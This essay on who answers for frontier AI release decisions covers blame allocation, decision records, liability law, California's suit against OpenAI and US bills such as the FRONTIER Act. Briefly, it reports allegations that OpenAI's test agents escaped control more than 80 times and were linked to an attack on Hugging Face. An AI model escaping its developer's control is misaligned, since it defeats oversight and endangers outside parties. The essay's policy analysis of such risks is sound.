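| Evaluator | The method and how often it worked | Publish after 30 days | Report to the company | The company, by ending the contract |
| Safety committee | Only the summary, but it could have asked for the report | Veto the release | Review severe risks | The board |
| Government testers | Nothing about the method | Warn a minister | Nothing, under a voluntary agreement | The minister and the legislature |

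Of the three, the committee bears most of the responsibility. It had the power and the duty to act, and its ignorance was negligent because it could have requested the full report. The manager who wrote the summary also contributed, despite not being a reviewer, as did any executive who gave the committee only an afternoon.

The evaluator did what its contract required, but it is partly responsible if it learned that the committee had not seen the report and still chose not to publish it. The testers bear little blame for missing the flaw unless they knew they had the wrong version and didn't say so.

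This verdict depends heavily on the committee having seen only the summary. If the committee had read the full report and approved anyway, the manager's role would matter much less, and investigators would have to ask why the committee accepted the risk. If the evaluator had never sent the full report, much of the blame would move to the evaluator. Investigators should therefore find out early who received which document and when.

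#### A safe model held back

Suppose a country requires a licence for frontier models, and a developer applies to release a model that is good at reading medical scans. Government testers report that the model gives dangerous help with biology, and the licensing authority refuses the application even though the health ministry supports it. Ten months later, a second team finds that the testers' scoring software had counted the model's refusals as dangerous answers.

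The developer knows what it lost and can appeal, but patients lost something too. If clinics would have used the model on 200,000 scans in those ten months, and it would have found two more cancers per thousand scans, 400 people were diagnosed later and don't know it. A clinic could find some of them by running the model on stored scans, but nobody has a reason to look unless someone has already questioned the refusal.

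The testers should have caught the error, because reading a few dozen of the model's answers would have revealed it. The authority could have asked for those answers, or licensed the model for hospitals only. But if the statute required it to consider only risks, it did its duty, and the legislature is responsible for leaving out the benefits. The health ministry gave the right advice and could do no more.

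Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to block a model. If they wrongly release it, they may face identifiable victims, their lawyers and the press, whereas if they wrongly block it, they usually face only the developer, whose complaint looks self-interested. A legislature could counter this incentive by making refusals expire unless the authority renews them with reasons, or by having a second team retest some of the blocked models each year.

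### A named owner, a record and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that companies and governments record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that named the person who made the decision but not those who challenged it, so that junior staff could object safely. The paper also asks for a tested power to stop, which the record would accompany.

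In the hypothetical release above, such a record would have included the evaluator's warning and a written reply, so the committee could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had warned it.

Two decisions from 2026 would not meet the proposal's requirements. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had a named owner, a date and an effective stop, but no public record shows whether CAISI or anyone else challenged it. OpenAI's researchers raised a challenge before the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but published accounts do not name the decision's owner.

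#### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

A company could appoint an owner for the release decision whose real job is to take the blame. Businesses already do something similar. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a consulting firm that advertised interim executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders start with a clean reputation. Their results also suggest that people would mostly punish whoever made the final choice and go easier on whoever delegated it.

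Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a senior owner for the decision, whom the company cannot replace to hide who was responsible. Reviewers would judge the owner on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics, rather than on the result. An owner who decided carefully would then have a defence if the decision turned out badly.

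People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the Zurich experiment, players who let a die choose the split lost 2.98 points if it picked the unfair one and 0.56 if it picked the fair one, even though they had all made the same decision. The punishers had set these amounts in advance for each possible result, so they meant to punish bad luck. A review panel would probably need to assess some decisions before it knew their outcomes, including decisions on releases that turn out to cause no harm.

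The paper concedes that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. For a model release, that may be a refusal. The paper also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review and could benefit if companies adopted it.

Naming an owner is therefore useful if the record also names the people who appointed the owner, set the timetable and decided what evidence to pass on. Otherwise, naming an owner would help the people who arranged a bad decision shift the blame to the person who signed it. The 9/11 Commission made the opposite mistake by deliberately assigning no individual blame for the failure to prevent the attacks. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson argues that leaving out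 individual blame made the report a poorer guide for future officials.

### Does approval protect the company?

No American court appears to have ruled on whether passing an audit or a government test shields an AI developer from liability. Following a safety rule is generally evidence that a company took care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more.

Whether a regulator's approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits can depend on the statute, as two Supreme Court cases on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that burst. The suit failed because the FDA had approved the device after a detailed review and the device statute barred states from adding different requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician sued after an injection of an anti-nausea drug led to the loss of her arm. The FDA had approved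 the drug's label, but the drug statute had no similar clause, and she kept her award.

No statute makes a CAISI test or an audit under the White House Accord a defence. Either could help a company argue that it behaved reasonably. But if the auditor reported a flaw that the company didn't fix, an injured person could use the report to prove that the company knew about it.

Congress could change this by combining federal review with a clause that bars state claims. Such a law would move authority from state courts and attorneys general to the federal reviewer, so the reviewer would need the skill and independence to replace them.

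Government reviewers are hard to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a Boeing 707 that caught fire in flight, because federal officials had discretion over how closely to inspect aircraft before certifying them. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, it let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without required test data, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. A law that specified exactly what AI testers must check would therefore make them easier to hold responsible than one that left the checks to their judgement.

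### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state can hold a developer responsible without a law on AI releases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It says the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with their protections removed. Because the suit is about testing rather than a release, it won't settle whether approval protects a company.

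The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

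The state claims that OpenAI's conduct and its statements about safety broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a large number of people. The nuisance claim is useful to the state because it allows a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests models.

The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It would be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer whom a false statement reached. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,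 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This argument resembles the excuse that someone else would have done it. It would matter if no developer knew how to test such models more safely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

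At his press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

### When nobody can see enough to judge

Part of California's case is about OpenAI's secrecy. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office says it still does not know the full scope of the problem. If so, the office can question OpenAI and ask a court to punish it, but lacks the evidence to judge its conduct.

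Often the people who know what happened cannot punish anyone, or the people who might demand consequences don't know enough to do so. METR, for example, has seen much of Anthropic's internal evidence but cannot penalise the company. Officials can examine models under the unpublished White House framework, but the public can't tell whether those officials followed it.

Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a jailbreak could help attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. A journalist could then at least ask who made the decision and whether anyone had objected. Someone with the right clearance, such as a judge or a legislative committee, would still need to read the evidence and be able to act on it. The reviewer should not be the official who decided what to keep secret, because that official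 might be hiding a mistake.

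## Choosing between one gatekeeper and several

Responsibility for a release would be easier to settle if a law gave someone the power to decide. No American statute does, and Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Companies, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several ways to assign that power. The proposals differ on who could refuse a release, on what grounds, and who could overrule the refusal.

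### Leaving the decision with the company

The Trump administration prefers to leave the decision with each company. The September accord makes every signatory responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds public trust (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). The case for this approach is that a company knows its own model best, can act at once, and will lose customers if it releases something dangerous.

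But a model can also hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, as it might if criminals used it to shut down a hospital. Self-policing also hasn't kept the government out of release decisions. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the White House already has a standing veto through export controls and uses it case by case, without comparing models systematically.

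OpenAI proposed in June to add a compulsory test but leave the release decision with the company. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money and a more senior place in government. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

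Under this plan, no official could hold back a model for political reasons, and the public would again learn what government testers had found. Khan accepts the first benefit but objects that more models could be released untested when CAISI is busy. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and developers submit five models on the same day with a 30-day deadline. CAISI would finish two, and the other three could be released untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A 30-day extension would let CAISI finish two more, leaving one untested.

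Khan's deeper objection is that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release, and a lawsuit afterwards doesn't undo a catastrophe.

### One agency that can refuse

Sexton wants a compulsory review that judges whether a model is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the market. The reviewer could be CAISI, funded with at least $100 million a year, or a licensed private organisation. Blocks would be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get models first.

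The main attraction of a single gatekeeper is equal treatment. Sexton doubts that officials would have reacted to a bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as they did to the one in Fable 5, and a single process for every developer would make such differences easier to see and challenge. But Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years over decisions while developers release models every few months, and that a president could use a licensing power to punish a company. A statute requiring evidence might not prevent this, because the president's appointees would still weigh that evidence.

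Anthropic has also asked for a law that would let the government block releases. According to Khan, it proposed a testing regime in June, modelled on aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The draft bill it showed lawmakers in October seems narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, says the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would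 also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The judge would protect a developer from a hostile official, which Anthropic has an obvious reason to want after June. But no one could stop a model unless Commerce and the judge both objected, which would block fewer safe models but let more dangerous ones through. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seems more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds the emergency power weak, but thinks the weakness might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use a stronger power responsibly.

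### A veto for each of several bodies

None of these proposals would give several federal agencies a veto each. Resistance to federal pre-emption is the closest thing to a campaign for separate powers. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act, which would for three years override state laws on developing AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the pre-emption clause drew immediate scrutiny from groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. California and New York can't veto a release now, but a state that kept its authority over developers could later create that power.

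If several agencies each had a veto, no single careless or politically loyal agency could let a dangerous model through, but a single hostile one could block a safe model. Even well-meaning reviewers wrongly block many more models when each has a veto. Each new veto would also make models harder to release, which is easier to justify for downloadable weights than for hosted models.

### Licensed private verifiers

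Most of the Great American AI Act draft became 11 separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they cleared a House committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's plan for private verifiers into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about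 any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that lawmakers can't write fixed rules for a technology that changes so fast. It says competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work failed in practice. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

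The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which encourages leniency. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Khan questions whether private verifiers are needed. Governments use them when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might be able to start sooner and would be easier to keep independent.

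Sexton objects that neither the draft act nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. Verifiers would gain the power to raise an alarm, and the Commerce Secretary the power to act on it. Fathom itself wants the government to have tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill would bar states from requiring approval as a condition of release, so they could no longer create their own power to block one. They could still enforce general laws, so a suit like California's against OpenAI would probably survive.

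The bill uses the same computing threshold as California's act, so it too might miss some of the most capable models. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

### A lead agency that must consult others

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the closest proposal to a lead agency with a duty to consult. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, in these steps:

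1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order based on a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
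4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. It can't challenge a provisional order there before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds.

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before Anthropic could ask a court to review the order's merits. But the company could have requested a hearing and the evidence against it, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

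This arrangement makes the Secretary clearly responsible, since the Secretary signs the order and gives the reasons. But the duty to consult is weak, because the Secretary has to consult only the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, and doesn't need that person's agreement. The NSA and the health department have no guaranteed say.

Other officials, including the president, would lose the power to stop a model. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign spying, which was the ground for the June letter.

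| Arrangement | Who proposes it | Who would gain stop power | Who would lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides and discloses | Trump administration; OpenAI, with a compulsory test | Nobody | Nobody |
| One licensing agency | Third Way; Anthropic in June | The agency | Developers, which could no longer release a model alone |
| Several bodies with vetoes | None of the federal proposals above | Each new veto holder | Developers and existing veto holders, which would need more consents for a release |
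| Lead agency that consults | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | Other federal officials, including the president |
| Licensed private verifiers | Draft Great American AI Act; FRONTIER Act; Fathom | Nobody directly; verifiers alert the Commerce Secretary | States, which could not require approval |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws that are less strict. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but President Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Self-policing could therefore remain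 federal policy for some time, even if most of Congress prefers something else.

### Who has the last word on each use

A release decision doesn't settle what the model may do afterwards. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) proposes leaving decisions about releasing dangerous capabilities to the developer or another authority that sees the risk early, while the organisation using the model makes the final decision on each important action. If an AI agent at a bank proposes a change to a payment system, the developer may see only a computer command, but the bank knows whether the change could interrupt payments and who has to approve it.

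Wang compares official frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none gives developers sole authority over how organisations use their models. Wang acknowledges that the paper is close to a particular system for approving and recording AI actions, which may bias it towards that approach.

The proposal would help a careful organisation prevent an agent's mistake. It would offer no protection when the user is a criminal group, because the criminals would decide whether their own attack went ahead. Wang also assumes that the organisation taking an action bears its consequences, but some of the worst harms would fall on outsiders. The proposal would let organisations that use AI stop individual actions, but it would not settle who can stop a release.

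### Four tools for agencies with shared powers

An agency that leads a review needs the expertise of other agencies, which may have little reason to help. The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi address this problem in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argue that coordination can preserve the benefits of having several agencies, such as different kinds of expertise, while reducing conflict and wasted work, and they discuss four main tools for achieving it.

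Duties to consult vary in strength. A weak one requires an agency only to ask for advice, a stronger one requires it to answer the advice publicly, and the strongest gives the other agency a veto. Advice can also carry more weight than its legal form suggests. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that may harm protected species. The officials' opinion is formally advisory, but the Supreme Court found in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that it has a "powerful coercive effect", because an agency that ignores it risks penalties.

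Agencies can also sign written agreements that divide tasks or share data. These are quick to make and need no new law, but courts usually can't enforce them. CAISI and AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, according to Transformer, yet AISI still lost early access to some models in September.

Joint rules bind more firmly. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency issued matching standards for car emissions and fuel economy, so carmakers could satisfy both with the same fleet. CAISI and the NSA could similarly adopt a single cyber test. Such rules take a long time to write, and either agency can delay them.

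Under central review, the president's staff settles conflicts. A White House office already reviews major regulations and collects other agencies' comments on them. Central review can end a deadlock quickly, but it lets political staff influence technical judgements, and Sexton objects to this influence in the handling of Fable 5.

### A procedure for one release

The procedure below combines a duty to consult, deadlines, and a requirement to answer objections. It would need a statute, because CAISI can't currently refuse a release.

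| Question | Rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens the review? | The developer files 45 days before release; CAISI opens one itself if the developer doesn't | Safe models wait too |
| What evidence do reviewers share? | CAISI, the NSA and the health department all get the version planned for release, the full test results and any outside evaluator's objections | More people hold valuable secrets, and one faulty test can mislead everyone |
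| What is the deadline? | Advice by day 20 and a decision by day 30, with one 15-day extension | Testers may miss flaws that take longer to find |
| What does silence mean? | An adviser's silence counts as no objection; CAISI's silence after the extension permits a hosted release but not publication of the weights | A dangerous hosted model could go out untested, and safe weights could wait until a court orders a decision |
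| Who settles disagreement? | CAISI answers objections in writing; the head of an objecting agency has five days to appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has five days to rule | A political appointee can overrule the testers |
| How does an emergency stop expire? | After 45 days, or 90 more if the Secretary makes a written finding; each renewal needs a new one | Officials must repeat the work, and a dangerous model could return if they miss the date |
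| Who hears appeals? | An independent panel rules within 14 days, then a federal court; the model stays blocked meanwhile | A developer that wins still loses weeks |

Suppose a developer wants to open a hosted model to the public on 1 June. It files on 17 April. The NSA and the health department send their advice by 7 May, and CAISI decides by 17 May. If the NSA disputes an approval, the Secretary must rule by 27 May, so the developer can still keep its launch date. If CAISI uses its extension and doesn't decide until 1 June, a dispute could delay the launch to 11 June.

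CAISI would have to give reasons for a refusal, which would lapse after 90 days unless CAISI renewed it on current evidence.

A longer review allows more thorough testing but delays release. If one model in 20 is dangerous, adding 60 days to a compulsory review delays 19 safe models for each dangerous one that testers can study more closely. The extra time is worthwhile only if it substantially improves the chance of finding the danger.

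The rule for missed review deadlines matters most when CAISI has too few staff. Letting a release proceed when its review is late keeps officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also gives developers a reason to submit models when the testers are overloaded. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would instead let a government stop releases by cutting CAISI's budget. The procedure accepts the risk of untested release only for hosted models, because Commerce can still suspend those.

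### Warning signs

A legislature could require CAISI to publish a few figures each year that would show whether the procedure was working:

- **Lapsed deadlines.** If many models go out because CAISI ran out of time, the compulsory test has become optional in practice. If CAISI uses the extension for nearly every model, the real deadline is 45 days.
- **Repeated overrides.** A Secretary who overrules the testers once may have good reasons. A run of overrides in favour of one company, or against one, suggests that something other than the evidence is deciding the result. If there are never any objections to override, the advisers may have given up.
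- **Companies choosing their reviewer.** Under a system of private verifiers, the figure to watch is how often a developer changes verifier soon after a critical report.
- **Stops outside the procedure.** A private request to delay a model, like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, leaves no order to appeal. Frequent requests of this kind would mean that officials were bypassing the safeguards in the law.

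Nobody outside government can check these figures if the rules are secret. In September, a coalition urged President Trump to publish the framework for voluntary reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).
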